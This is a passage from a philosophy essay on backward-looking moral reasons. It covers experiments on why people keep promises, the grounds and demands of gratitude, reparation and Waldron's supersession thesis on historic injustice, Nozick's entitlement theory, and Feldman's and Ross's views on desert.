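Economists have asked a related question about what motivates people to keep promises. One explanation is that people dislike letting others down, so a promise affects them by changing what they think the other person expects. Another is that people simply want to keep their word. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) looked for evidence of the first. In their game, one player decided whether to trust a second, who could send a message beforehand. Many second players used the message to promise that they would behave well. Communication made second players more trustworthy and led them to think the first player expected more of them. Those who thought more was expected of them were also more likely to honour the trust.

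Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, pointed out that this does not separate the two explanations, because the promise and the change in beliefs always occurred together. People who already intend to behave well may also assume that others can predict this, which would produce the same correlation. So he designed an experiment in which some players faced a person whose expectations came from somebody else's promise.

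He recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, for six sessions of eight rounds. In each round the students chatted in pairs through a computer, sending two short messages each. The computer then picked one of each pair as the decider. She could keep €14 and leave her partner with nothing, or take €10 and give the partner a five-in-six chance of €12. In 79% of cases the messages included a promise to choose the generous option. Before the decision, the computer gave half of the deciders a new partner from another pair. It told the deciders, but not the recipients, about the switch. Deciders with a new partner could read that person's earlier chat, and nearly all did, so they knew whether he had received a promise from someone else.

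Deciders who had promised and kept their partner chose generously 73% of the time. Among those who had promised and then met a stranger who had received a promise from someone else, the figure was 54%, about the same as the 52% for deciders who had made no promise and kept their partner. If people cared only about what the other person expects, the switch should not have mattered, because recipients could not tell whether it had happened. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two groups of promisors put their partners' expectations at 0.80 and 0.76.

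Vanberg compared session averages, which gave him only six independent observations. The gap between 73% and 54% went the same way in every session, which gave his test statistic the highest value possible with six sessions. The difference in beliefs was not statistically significant, but with so few observations that is weak evidence that it was zero. Still, it looks much too small to account for a 19-point gap in behaviour. Deciders who made no promise were no more generous to their chat partner than to a stranger. These groups were small, but the result counts against the explanation that a friendly chat made people generous towards their partner whatever they had promised.

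Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their promises for its own sake. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) found that promisors do respond to what they think the promisee expects. Both results can be correct if people feel answerable mainly for expectations they have raised themselves. Vanberg's data also do not count against Scanlon, because another person had created the expectations that failed to move the switched deciders, and Principle F applies only to someone who has deliberately given the assurance. Vanberg's experiment separates the effect of expectations in general from the effect of one's own promise, but it does not separate Scanlon's theory from Owens's.

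These experiments show what moves people, not what they ought to do. The deciders might have kept their word because they recognised a real obligation, or because their parents had trained them to feel uncomfortable breaking it. An act consequentialist such as Peter Singer, who thinks a habit of keeping promises is worth having because it usually does good, could accept all of Vanberg's figures and still say that a decider ought to have broken her promise if she knew that would do more good.

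## Why gratitude is owed for a past act

In one of the four pasts, Ana once gave up a day to help you, which seems to be a reason to spend your free afternoon with her. Unlike someone who has made a promise, you did nothing to create this reason. Ana created it, perhaps without being asked.

### Being grateful and being glad

People use the word "grateful" for two different attitudes. You can be grateful that it didn't rain on your wedding day, and you can be grateful to Ana for helping you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* describes being grateful *that* as a relation between a person and a welcome fact, and being grateful *to* as a relation between a beneficiary, a benefactor and something the benefactor did. Many philosophers now think that only being grateful *to* someone is really gratitude, because being grateful that it didn't rain is just being glad that it didn't.

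Suppose a stranger saves your life at great risk to herself. You are glad that she saved you, but you never think about her, don't care what happens to her, and would not make even a small effort to help her. In that case, you are not grateful to her.

Gladness can be entirely about how things are now. If your cellar is dry, you may be equally glad whether Ana cleared a blocked ditch for your sake or a storm did, but you have someone to be grateful to only if Ana cleared it. Telech (2026), in *Gratitude's Fitting Growth*, calls gratitude a backward-looking emotion because it represents a past action as a benefit that someone gave out of good will. Gratitude is fitting only if the action really was such a benefit.

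Not everyone agrees that the benefactor must be an agent. Sean McAleer mentions a prospector who finds gold and says he is grateful to the mountain. Tony Manela replies that the prospector either treats the mountain as a person or is simply glad he found gold.

### What the benefactor must have done

Philosophers have proposed that you owe someone gratitude only if she benefited you, acted from good will, made some sacrifice, and did more than she owed you. What Ana did that day meets all four conditions. We can find out which ones matter by looking at cases that lack one of them.

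Most philosophers agree that gratitude doesn't require an actual benefit. In *Gratitude, Self-Interest, and Love*, Berkovski (2014) imagines that you ask a friend for a loan and he sells his shares to raise it, but someone steals the money before it reaches you. Berkovski thinks you should be grateful for the effort, though you owe your friend less than if the money had arrived. Someone who tries to hurt you and fails by chance still deserves your resentment, so it would be odd if someone who tries to help you and fails by chance deserved no gratitude. The Stoic Seneca went further and held that "the benefit is the intention of the giver", and that the gold or silver is only its raw material. But you may owe nothing to a helper who injures you by taking a risk she should have known about.

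Good will is harder to give up as a condition for gratitude. If Ana cleared the ditch to drain her own field and didn't know this would keep your cellar dry, you don't seem to owe her anything. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that in such a case you would reasonably feel no gratitude. Manela states the condition more precisely, requiring that the benefactor act intentionally under the description "benefiting you". Patrick Fitzgerald disagrees, suggesting that the Dalai Lama should be grateful to the Chinese government because its persecution gave him the chance to become more virtuous. Manela thinks the Dalai Lama should appreciate the opportunity without being grateful to the people who were trying to harm him.

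Gratitude can be owed even when good will was not the only motive. Berkovski imagines that Wilfred has found three lost rings and can return just one. The first belongs to a heartbroken bride who offers no reward, the second to a rich woman who offers a large reward but has no special use for the ring, and the third to a heartbroken bride who offers a large reward. Wilfred returns the third, which suggests that he wanted both to help and to be paid. Berkovski says that on the usual account this bride owes him gratitude as well as the reward.

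The requirement that a benefactor sacrifice something would rule out gratitude to an omnipotent god, who could give you anything without effort. Its defenders can answer that even such a god gives up the chance to benefit someone else instead. But the size of the sacrifice seems to affect how much gratitude you owe more than whether you owe any. If Ana had spent only ten minutes helping you, you might still owe her thanks and a willingness to spend ten minutes on her.

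Philosophers disagree most about whether you owe gratitude for benefits you already had a right to. If you lend someone money and he repays it on time, you don't owe him gratitude. Coleen Macnamara argues that this extends to everything people owe you. As Roberts and Telech (2019) summarise her argument in *The Moral Psychology of Gratitude*, requiring you to be grateful for such a thing would forbid you to regard it as already yours. David Lyons allows a small exception. He thinks you may owe a lifeguard no gratitude for saving you, since that is his duty, but you may owe him gratitude for having freely taken on the duty. You could likewise owe someone gratitude for making a promise. Even if Ana owed you her day because she had promised it, she didn't have to make the promise.

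Segal (2025), in *Gratitude for What We Are Owed*, thinks the exceptions are much wider. In one of his cases, a swimmer caught in a riptide is about to drown, and a trained rescuer in a nearby boat can reach her without serious danger. He would wrong her by staying in the boat, so he owes her the rescue, yet she surely owes him gratitude for it. In another case, someone apologises for a joke that hurt a friend. The friend had a right to the apology but should still appreciate it. Segal's explanation is that some duties require us to show good will, by treating another person's ends as our own, and good will is exactly what gratitude responds to. Repaying a loan is different because you can do it without any good will.

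If Segal is right, good will matters most, and going beyond duty is usually a sign of it. An example from Terrance McConnell causes some trouble for both conditions. A student whose teacher requires her to volunteer somewhere chooses your charity. She isn't going beyond her duty or doing anything especially praiseworthy, but McConnell thinks you owe her gratitude. A defender of good will could reply that although she had to pick some charity, picking yours was a small kindness.

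Whether you owe gratitude also depends on what happens afterwards. If the giver later recklessly destroys the gift or tries to make you feel guilty about it, you may no longer owe her anything. Roslyn Weiss argues that a benefactor who later demands repayment turns her gift into a loan.

### What a grateful person does

When you make a promise, you usually commit to doing a particular thing by a particular time. If you promised to help Ana this afternoon, you can't help her next Tuesday instead. But when you return a kindness Ana did you, you can decide how and when to do it. Some philosophers think a grateful person won't return a favour too quickly, or with something too similar, because that would look like settling a debt.

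What you owe is also more varied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides gratitude into beliefs, feelings, thanks and conduct. You should remember what Ana did, wish her well, tell her you appreciate it, and be more willing than before to help her. Seneca considered people who forget a kindness the worst ingrates, perhaps because remembering is the easiest part. Since nobody can produce a belief or feeling at will, most philosophers doubt that you can have a strict duty to feel grateful, though you can control whether you thank and help her.

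A. D. M. Walker argued that a grateful person returns a kindness mainly because doing so will do the benefactor good. If helping Ana in return were only a way of expressing your thanks, Walker pointed out, you would have no special reason to help her secretly. But someone who lost interest in helping a benefactor on realising that he would get no credit for it would seem ungrateful. Your reason to help Ana therefore concerns the future as well as the past. You aim at her good, as you might aim at Ben's, but her good has a special claim on you because of her past kindness.

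Some sceptics argue that so much freedom is incompatible with a strict duty. Manela replies that sometimes there is no freedom. In a case that Segal takes from him, a business owner is choosing where to open a new shop. One location would be marginally more profitable but would ruin a small competitor, who heroically saved the owner's life years ago and asks him not to open there. Driving a competitor out of business is normally permissible, but doing it to this one for a marginal gain seems wrong, and the owner can't excuse it by promising to return the favour some other time.

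Immanuel Kant thought that part of a debt of gratitude could never be repaid, because anything you do for your benefactor is a response to her having acted first. This seems true, but it doesn't follow that you must spend your life repaying her. A small kindness may call for no more than an occasional small one in return. You could even end up even with her by accident, if you helped a stranger and later discovered that she had helped you years before.

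### A debt that Ana cannot collect

If you promised Ana the afternoon, she can insist on having it. Many philosophers think that if you owe something to a particular person, that person has a claim to it and may demand it. Most also think that if Ana did you a favour, you owe gratitude to her and not to the world in general. But few think she could demand a favour in return, and these three views cannot all be correct.

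Christopher Wellman denies that gratitude is a duty. He thinks it is a virtue, and that ingratitude is bad but not wrong, since we usually respond to it by criticising the person's character. This makes it hard to explain the shop case, where the owner seems to wrong the man who saved his life.

Other philosophers keep the duty of gratitude but weaken the benefactor's claim to it. Darwall suggests that a benefactor may resent ingratitude even though she may not demand gratitude. Manela thinks she has an *imperfect right*, which allows her to remonstrate. Segal explains remonstrating as pressing someone with reasons he already has but isn't acting on, for example by saying "You're really going to refuse, after I gave up a day for you?" Other people might remind you of what Ana did, but only she can complain in this way. If you refuse her and later regret it, you owe her the apology. Both facts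 suggest that you owe the duty to Ana, even though she has no power to enforce it.

Adrienne Martin has answered the puzzle in two ways. In *What Kind of a Debt Is a Debt of Gratitude?*, she argues that someone who invests in another person may urge gratitude but not demand it, and may feel let down by ingratitude but not resentful. On this answer, a benefactor's words have less force than a promisee's. In her chapter of Roberts and Telech's collection, she argues instead that a benefactor's words have a narrower scope. A promisee can tell you what to do, whereas a benefactor can tell you only to be grateful and must let you decide how. This fits the freedom beneficiaries usually have, but it lets a benefactor make a kind of demand, which many people would find distasteful.

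Roberts and Telech think that even remonstrating is out of keeping with generosity, which is giving without requiring a return. They suggest that the debt is mainly something for the beneficiary to feel, as a lasting bond rather than a bill. But a person can have the right to do something ungenerous, as when a rich creditor presses a poor debtor for money the debtor owes him. Gratitude seems special because, as Weiss points out, demanding a return can cancel the debt. A creditor's demand doesn't change what the borrower owes, but if Ana demands a favour, she casts doubt on whether her day was a gift. This would explain why she can't demand the favour even though you owe it to her.

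Ana may not be able to cancel the duty out of kindness either. She can release you from a promise, but Barbara Herman, whose view Segal cites, has argued that benefactors cannot release people from gratitude. If Ana says "Don't mention it", you may not need to send flowers, but it would still be ungrateful to ignore her when she is in trouble.

### Berkovski's doubt

Berkovski argues that there is no duty of gratitude. Some people do favours expecting a return, even if only thanks or a mention in a charity's annual report. If you accept a favour knowing this and then give nothing back, you are cheating. Berkovski calls the duty to make that return *market gratitude*, and thinks it is just the ordinary duty to honour a bargain. Thomas Hobbes thought all gratitude was of this kind, because he believed people always give for their own good.

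Berkovski, unlike Hobbes, accepts that people sometimes help one another out of disinterested good will. But he thinks such good will gives no basis for a duty of gratitude. A disinterested benefactor wants only to benefit you, and has succeeded once you accept the benefit. Seneca admitted this but added that you still owe him something extra. Berkovski thinks modern philosophers have the same "conceptual double vision".

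Berkovski gives the example of a man who saves another from bankruptcy out of good will. The rescued man thanks him as well as he can and praises him publicly. Years later the rescuer faces bankruptcy himself, and the man he saved refuses to help, though he easily could. Defenders of gratitude would call this typical ingratitude. So the thanks and praise were not enough, and the man seems to remain in debt until he gives back something of roughly equal value. According to Berkovski, only an exchange could create such a debt, and there was no exchange. It is also unclear why the beneficiary should owe the rescuer more than a bystander does, since anyone can approve of a kind act.

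This argument infers what the beneficiary owes from what the benefactor wanted, but the two can differ, as duties of reparation show. If you break Ana's window, you owe her something because of what you did to her, whatever she hopes to get from you. Similarly, the rescuer's act could ground a duty that he never aimed to create. The bystander can approve of the rescue, but the rescuer did not help the bystander. Berkovski could still ask why receiving help should ground a duty in the way that causing damage does. Defenders of gratitude may have to say, as Ross did about promises, that there is no further explanation.

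Berkovski allows that gratitude might be a basic duty, but thinks that if so, it applies only to help from strangers. Friends, colleagues, teachers and students help one another because their relationships consist partly of mutual services. An instructor who writes a reference for a student he hardly remembers does it because she was his student. Berkovski would prefer to explain help from strangers the same way. Borrowing from the sociologist Georg Simmel, he suggests that any transfer of something valuable creates a relationship, and that accepting it changes your reasons in later dealings with the giver.

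Reciprocity of this kind is still backward-looking, because you have a reason to help the rescuer now only if you accepted his help before. So the past matters even if Berkovski is right that people misname the duty. His theory has more difficulty with the stolen loan, because no money reached you. He understands transfer broadly, so he can count your friend's effort as something transferred, but then the good will behind the effort again seems to explain the duty.

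### Adam Smith and the flute

Gratitude sometimes depends on how things turn out as well as on what the benefactor intended. In Telech's main example, Tim's aunt Ida gives him a baroque flute when he is eleven. He is touched, thanks her and forgets about it. At seventeen he starts playing it, and by his mid-thirties he is a world-famous flautist who has found his calling. He is now much more grateful to Ida than he was as a boy, although he knows she was no kinder than he thought at the time.

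Adam Smith noticed in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that gratitude depends on more than the benefactor's motives. According to Telech, Smith justified this by its usefulness to society. The justification might be that if people get more thanks for help that succeeds, they have more reason to see it through. On this view, at least part of the explanation of what Tim owes his aunt is forward-looking.

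Telech objects that usefulness is the wrong kind of reason. If a demon threatened to torture you unless you admired him, you would have a reason to try to admire him, but he wouldn't be admirable. Similarly, it may be useful for Tim to become more grateful even if Ida doesn't deserve his gratitude. The Stanford entry raises the same objection to Fitzgerald, who counts strengthening the community among the reasons for acting gratefully. Someone who returns a favour only for that purpose may be a good citizen, but if he doesn't think his benefactor deserves the favour, it is hard to call him grateful.

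Telech's explanation is that Ida's good will included her hope that the flute would enrich Tim's life, as well as her intention to give it to him. When that hope comes true, Tim has more to be grateful for. If he had instead sold the flute to buy a train ticket and met his future wife on the train, he could be very glad of the gift, but on Telech's view he would not owe Ida more gratitude, because she never hoped for that. So later events can change how much gratitude is fitting, but only by fulfilling hopes the giver had when she gave the gift.

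A follower of Smith could accept the point about Tim's reasons and use Rawls's distinction between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it. Society might be better off if people thanked successful benefactors more. Within that practice, Tim would be grateful because of what Ida did and what came of it, without thinking about society. Usefulness would then explain why we have this habit, but it would leave open Telech's question of whether the habit leads Tim to respond to Ida correctly.

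### Games with the same payoffs

Economists can test whether people respond to how they came to be offered something. In an *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003) used small versions of the game and varied the other offers available to the proposer.

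Suppose the proposer offers you 2 of 10 units. The offer looks greedy if he could have split the money equally, but almost generous if his only alternative was to keep all 10. Either way, you can accept 2 and leave him with 8, or reject the offer and leave both of you with nothing. Someone who cared only about how much each player ends up with would give the same answer in both cases. But Falk and colleagues found that people rejected identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. They concluded that economists cannot define the value of an action purely by its consequences, without considering the alternatives. Their results are consistent with models in which people care about both the other player's intentions and the final distribution.

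This experiment is close to the change-only-the-past test, because the present choice and its payoffs stay the same and only the alternative the proposer turned down varies. However, it is mainly evidence about resentment. A player who rejects an offer gives up money to punish the proposer, and the result shows that people care about the proposer's intentions when they think he treated them badly. They might care less about his intentions when he treats them well.

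Trust games are relevant to gratitude. One player can pass money to another, who then decides how much to return. McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003), in *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*, contrasted models based only on outcomes with models in which players respond to each other's intentions. On their account, a player who sends money back is reciprocating only if she interprets the original transfer as an act of trust. An outcome-based model predicts that, if the payoffs are the same, she will return as much to someone who had no choice about the transfer as to someone who chose to trust her.

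People also return money in trust games for reasons other than reciprocity. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, pointed out that experiments using only a trust game assume that players are neither altruistic nor averse to inequality. A player who likes giving, or who dislikes having more than her partner, will send something back whatever her partner did. Cox therefore compared behaviour across three games, including controls in which one player has no decision to make, so the other has no kindness to respond to. Only the amount returned beyond what players give in such a control is evidence of reciprocity.

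Even a clear finding of reciprocity would be only indirect evidence about gratitude. A player who passes money in a trust game usually hopes to get more back, so on Weiss's view she is making a loan or an investment rather than a gift. The player who returns money does so at once, in cash, and often in proportion to what she received. People settle debts this way, and some philosophers say a grateful person should avoid repaying a favor like this. The returning player might feel grateful, but she might also think that keeping everything would be unfair. Like Vanberg's results about promises, these experiments are about what motivates people, not what they owe.

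Experiments in Papua New Guinea bear more directly on the feeling of being in someone's debt. People playing the ultimatum game there commonly rejected offers of more than half the money. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook, suggests that they may have wanted to avoid the social debt that comes with a large gift they would struggle to repay. Seneca had a similar concern when he warned his readers to choose their benefactors more carefully than their moneylenders, since a moneylender is finished with you once you have paid. But the textbook also suggests that the players may have disliked very unequal divisions, even in their own favour, and we cannot tell which explanation is right from their refusals alone.

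## Reparation and desert

In the last of the four pasts, you carelessly damaged something of Ana's. Suppose it was her bicycle, which you backed your car over.

### What a wrongdoer owes

Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, distinguishes compensation, reparation and restitution. *Compensation* is any effort to offset a loss, whoever makes it and whether or not anybody did wrong, as when an insurance company pays homeowners after a flood. *Reparation* is redress that a wrongdoer gives to the party it injured, such as West Germany's payments to Israel after the Second World War. *Restitution* is the return of the very thing that someone wrongfully took, to the person who has a right to it.

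One wrong can call for both restitution and reparation. In *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, Lambrecht (2025) gives the example of a thief who keeps a bicycle for a month. He must give it back and pay the owner's bus fares. If he has destroyed it, he can't return it, but he still owes the owner something, perhaps money and an apology.

Restitution depends on who has the right to the thing, not on who suffered. In one of Harrison's cases, a group is selling its land when another group seizes it. The seizers owe the land to the buyers, though they may owe the sellers reparation for the delay. A museum that returns a looted religious object makes restitution even if the object's absence has left nobody worse off.

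Harrison includes apology in reparation because he thinks a wrongdoer acts as if the victim were not his equal in worth, and money alone doesn't correct that. Andrew Cohen, whose book on apologies Butt (2024) discusses, holds that corrective justice, which concerns righting wrongs, includes some rights and duties of apology even for wrongs done long ago.

Now suppose that Ben has lost his bicycle in a flood. He and Ana each need $200 for a new one, they would benefit equally, and you have only $200. Most people would say you should pay Ana. Ross similarly thought that, other things being equal, we should pay our debts before giving the same money to charity. Your duty to Ana doesn't depend on her need. If she were rich enough not to notice the loss, you would still owe her the $200, although Ben's greater need might then outweigh the debt.

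If a neighbour buys Ben a bicycle, you no longer have a reason to buy him one. Harrison thinks reparation is different. He imagines an innocent group compensating people whom another group has robbed, and says the robbers still owe their victims something, however much others help them. This is convincing for the apology, since your neighbour can't apologise to Ana on your behalf, but less so for the money. If the neighbour has already given Ana a new bicycle, another $200 from you would leave her better off than if you had never touched the old one. Perhaps you should pay the neighbour instead.

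### How well off would Ana have been?

To make up for a loss, you need to know how big it is. According to Lambrecht, philosophers who base redress on injury usually define injury as a fall in someone's well-being below a *baseline*, which is usually how well off she would have been without the wrong.

Suppose Ana's well-being was 60 before you wrecked her bicycle and is 50 a year later. If the baseline is her level before the accident, you owe her 10. But suppose that with the bicycle she could have taken a job across town and would now be at 80. The usual baseline is the level she would be at now without the accident, so on that baseline you owe her 30. This seems fairer, because the lost job is part of the damage you did. However, the 80 is an estimate of something that never happened, and she might have hated the job and left after a week.

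Ana's own choices further complicate the calculation. If she works overtime and raises herself from 50 to 70, the gap shrinks to 10, but it seems unfair that you should owe less because she worked hard. If she refuses a free replacement out of spite and sinks to 30, the gap grows to 50, and you could reasonably object to paying for the extra 20. *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, reports that David Miller has examined when victims' responses should affect their compensation. Both examples suggest that you owe Ana for the loss your act caused, which can differ from the present gap. Working out that loss requires judging how she could reasonably have responded.

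The baseline is much less certain for older wrongs. Suppose that settlers took a farm worth 100 from a family 150 years ago. If the family had kept it, it would now be worth about 445 if its value had grown by 1% a year, or about 8,400 at 3% a year. If each of six generations had a four-in-five chance of keeping the farm, the chance that the family would still own it is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If they had sold it, we would have to guess what they would have done with the money. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks this uncertainty is a serious obstacle to reparation for historic wrongs. *Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"* (2011), a Turtle Talk blog post introducing a critic's reply to Waldron, lists this difficulty first among Waldron's arguments.

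A defender of reparation can reply that not knowing how much someone owes doesn't show that he owes nothing. Courts estimate the future earnings of injured people, and they could settle on a sum that most reasonable assumptions support. This works well for the bicycle but less well for the farm, because one reasonable assumption is that a bad harvest would have ruined the family within twenty years.

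The gap can also close without any reparation. Harrison imagines three groups of explorers on a small planet, each living well on its own bundle of resources. The Bs seize part of the As' bundle, which reduces the As from, say, 100 to a bare subsistence of 50. Generations later, every bundle has run down and everyone lives at 50. The As would now be at 50 even if the Bs had taken nothing, so Harrison says the Bs don't owe them reparation. He makes an exception for any As who survive from the earlier period, and he thinks the group may still have a right to get its land back.

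Lambrecht believes it is a mistake to make injury a condition of redress. He uses Arthur Ripstein's example of a man who gets into a stranger's house while she is away, sleeps in her bed and leaves without her ever finding out. The man has wronged her, even though she is as well off as she would otherwise have been.

The *non-identity problem*, which Derek Parfit introduced, is more troublesome for historic wrongs. If the settlers had not taken the farm, members of the family would have married different people, and their present descendants would not exist. So there is no level of well-being they would have had, and therefore no baseline. David Heyd, in the same journal issue as Miller, argues that we can't avoid the problem by treating the victim as a group that outlives its members.

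Lambrecht's alternative is that a person has a claim to redress if and only if someone has wronged her, even if the wrong did not make her worse off. The baseline may still help to set the amount owed, but it doesn't determine whether anything is owed. This view gives the right answer about the man in the stranger's bed, who owes her an apology. The difficulty is showing that anyone has wronged the descendants as well as their ancestors. One answer is that whoever inherits the debt and fails to pay it wrongs descendants who already exist, so this failure cannot have affected whether they came into existence.

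### When circumstances change

Waldron's other argument, in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004), is that a situation that was unjust when it began can become just because circumstances have changed. He says that the injustice has then been *superseded*.

He illustrates this with several groups on a large plain, each of which has its own waterhole. Out of greed, group F forces its way into group G's waterhole and refuses to share its own, which is unjust. A drought then dries up every waterhole in the east of the plain except G's. The Fs now need G's water to live, and G would have to share it with them even if they had never invaded. So the Fs' use of the waterhole is no longer unjust, although the invasion was.

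We can apply the change-only-the-past test to this case. If the Fs had stayed peacefully at their own waterhole until it dried up, they would have the same right to drink from G's. The two cases differ in whether the Fs owe G anything for the invasion. Waldron treats this as a separate question about remedies, and his thesis leaves it open.

In another version, the invasion itself creates the Fs' need for G's water. They settle beside the waterhole and are stranded there when the drought comes, although they could have reached water in the west if they had stayed at home. Waldron is willing to concede that the invaders deserve less water, but their infant children have done nothing wrong and would die on the journey west. So he thinks the results of an injustice can be among the changes that supersede it. Critics object that this gives people an incentive to seize land and hold on to it.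 Waldron replies that the thesis might still be true, and that we shouldn't pretend otherwise to discourage wrongdoing.

Waldron developed the argument for New Zealand. An official tribunal found that the British had acted unconscionably when they acquired most of the South Island from the Ngai Tahu, a Maori tribe. The British paid just over £14,750 for 34 million acres and left the tribe with 35,000 acres. Waldron accepts that this was unjust. But the population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, most people live in cities, and the settlers' descendants are not going to leave. He finds it incredible that justice should require the same division of land now as it did then. He argues against the idea that land titles simply revert to their original owners, but says that people may properly demand apologies and that the victims' descendants may be due at least symbolic compensation.

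Harrison replies that changed circumstances may rule out restitution without ruling out reparation. If returning the land would leave innocent people destitute, its present occupants can still pay into a fund, reserve government positions for the victims' descendants, or help them buy land as it comes up for sale. Even if everyone were living at subsistence, the occupants could apologise. This is persuasive, but Waldron had already allowed for apologies, so their disagreement is about large transfers of wealth. Harrison is right that a drought or a growing population does not by itself cancel a debt that people could pay without hardship.

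Other critics question how often supersession happens. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron has shown only that it is possible in certain limited circumstances, and that it isn't clear whether these existed in colonised Australia. In *The Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, the Indigenous legal scholar Christie quotes Waldron's remark that everything depends on which circumstances are morally significant. Christie objects that in practice the settlers' ideas of justice decide the matter, so Indigenous law counts for little in judging whether Indigenous claims have lapsed.

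Supersession can also be partial or temporary. If a new waterhole appeared near the Fs' old home, they might have to leave G's. In a later reply to his critics, Waldron agreed that supersession is a matter of degree. He also accepted that when it ends a claim to restitution, compensation for the original wrong is still due, so the past still affects what people owe after it no longer determines who should have the land.

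### How a distribution came about

Waldron contrasts his thesis with the theory of the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who made history central to justice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On Nozick's *entitlement theory*, you have a right to something if you justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or justly received it from someone with a right to it. A principle of rectification deals with holdings acquired in other ways, such as by theft or fraud.

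Nozick called these *historical principles*, because they make the justice of a distribution depend on how it came about. On an *end-result principle*, it depends only on the present structure of the distribution. For example, a strict egalitarian might say that a distribution is just if and only if everyone has the same amount. Nozick pointed out that on any end-result principle, it is exactly as just for you to have 10 and Ana 5 as for you to have 5 and Ana 10.

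Suppose that Ana has $70 and Ben has $30. Each started with $50, and either Ben freely paid Ana $20 to repair his shed or Ana stole $20 from him. The egalitarian would say in both cases that the distribution is unjust and that Ana should give Ben $20. Nozick would say that she should return the $20 if she stole it but may keep it if she earned it. The two principles can also disagree about an equal distribution. If Ana had justly acquired $70 and Ben, who had $30, then stole $20 from her, each would have $50. The egalitarian would not object, but Nozick would say that Ben must give the money back.

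In Nozick's best-known example, a million people each willingly pay an extra 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. If the original distribution was just, Nozick asked, how can voluntary payments make the new one unjust? G. A. Cohen replied that a large fortune can give its owner power over people who never agreed to the payments, including the fans' children. If Cohen is right, the present distribution matters somewhat in its own right, but it doesn't follow that history is irrelevant.

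The baseline problem is especially awkward for Nozick, whose principle of rectification relies on estimates of what would have happened without the injustice. Most large holdings have some injustice in their past. He suggested that, without better information, a rough rule might be to organise society so that the worst-off group does as well as possible, since that group probably includes many of the victims' descendants. So a historical theory may have to use an end-result rule in practice because the relevant history is unknown.

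Nozick accepted that circumstances can limit historical rights. He too discussed a desert in which every waterhole but one dries up, and he denied that the owner of the remaining one could charge whatever he liked for water. His theory can accommodate Waldron's drought because a right that depends on the past can also depend on other things.

### Deserving

Nozick also considered the principle that people should receive goods according to their moral merit. He classed it as historical, but unlike his own theory it is *patterned*, meaning it requires people's shares to vary with some feature they have. If Ben wins a bet, Nozick's theory gives him a right to his winnings, even though he doesn't deserve them.

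Desert has three parts: a person, the thing she deserves, and the basis on which she deserves it. For example, Ana deserves a prize for digging the village's drainage ditch. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *Justice and Personal Desert* (1963) that the basis must be a fact about the person. A teacher may have a reason to give a student a high grade because a low one would break his mother's heart, but that doesn't make him deserve it. Feinberg also distinguished desert from qualifying under a rule. The best runner may deserve to win a race, but if she trips and finishes second, she has no right to the gold medal.

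The standard view is that desert depends on what has already happened. James Rachels thought that people deserve things only for their past actions. Miller allowed present facts as well, but denied that people can deserve something because of the good it would do. If they could, an innocent man would deserve prison whenever locking him up would prevent a riot.

Some ordinary claims about desert don't seem to concern the past. For example, people say that the best-qualified applicant deserves the job, and employers mostly care about how well she will do it. A defender of the standard view can answer that she deserves it for her present abilities, or for the work she did to acquire them. He could also say that "deserves" here means only that she is the right person to hire.

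### Medals before the mission

Fred Feldman challenged the standard view that desert depends only on the past in *Desert: Reconsideration of Some Received Wisdom* (1995). Suppose some soldiers volunteer for a mission that they know will kill them, and their commander wants to honour them before they leave. Feldman thinks they deserve this honour now for the sacrifice they are going to make, so the basis of their desert lies in the future.

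One answer is that the soldiers deserve the honour for having volunteered, which they have already done. We can test this by changing only the future. Suppose two platoons, Red and Blue, volunteer for similar missions with equal courage, and both receive medals on Monday. On Tuesday, the Red soldiers die, while headquarters cancels the Blue mission because of fog. If the soldiers deserved the medals only for volunteering, both platoons deserved them equally. But the Blue soldiers seem to have deserved an honour for courage, not the honour due to people who gave their lives. To that extent, Feldman seems right that the soldiers didn't deserve the medals only for volunteering.

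Another answer is that the commander is honouring the soldiers in advance, just as a customer may pay a builder who hasn't yet earned the money. The Red soldiers may deserve the honour only from Tuesday, even if Monday is the last day they could enjoy it. Armies award medals to the dead, so it isn't odd to deserve one after death. Feldman has to insist that the soldiers already deserve the honour on Monday, and our intuitions may not be precise enough to settle this.

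Neither answer applies as easily to a child with a fatal illness, who may seem to deserve a wonderful holiday because of the suffering ahead of her. She hasn't volunteered for anything, and her suffering won't earn her a holiday. Defenders of the standard view may say that her present illness is the basis of her desert, or that we want to give her the holiday out of compassion and use "deserve" loosely.

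If Feldman is right, the commander's reason to honour the soldiers rests on their future sacrifice, which the ceremony doesn't cause. The reason is then neither backward-looking nor forward-looking in the sense used so far. A utilitarian who counts only the effects of the ceremony would leave this reason out, as he leaves out the reason a promise gives.

### Happiness in proportion to virtue

Feldman, a consequentialist, has defended a theory on which pleasure is worth more when the person who has it deserves it. Many philosophers who reject consequentialism also think it is good for people to get what they deserve. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross counted happiness in proportion to virtue as one of four things that are good in themselves, along with virtue, knowledge and pleasure. He imagined two universes with the same total amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous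 are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the other, the virtuous are miserable and the vicious are happy. He thought very few people would hesitate to call the first universe much better.

We can express this as a formula, though Ross did not. Suppose Ana deserves a happiness of 8 and Ben a happiness of 2 because of how they have lived. Let *H* be their total happiness, and let *M* be the mismatch, or how far Ana's happiness is from 8 plus how far Ben's is from 2. The value of a distribution is then *H* − *wM*, where *w* is the weight given to desert.

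| Ana's happiness | Ben's happiness | *H* | *M* | Value if *w* = 0.5 | Value if *w* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 4 | −8 |
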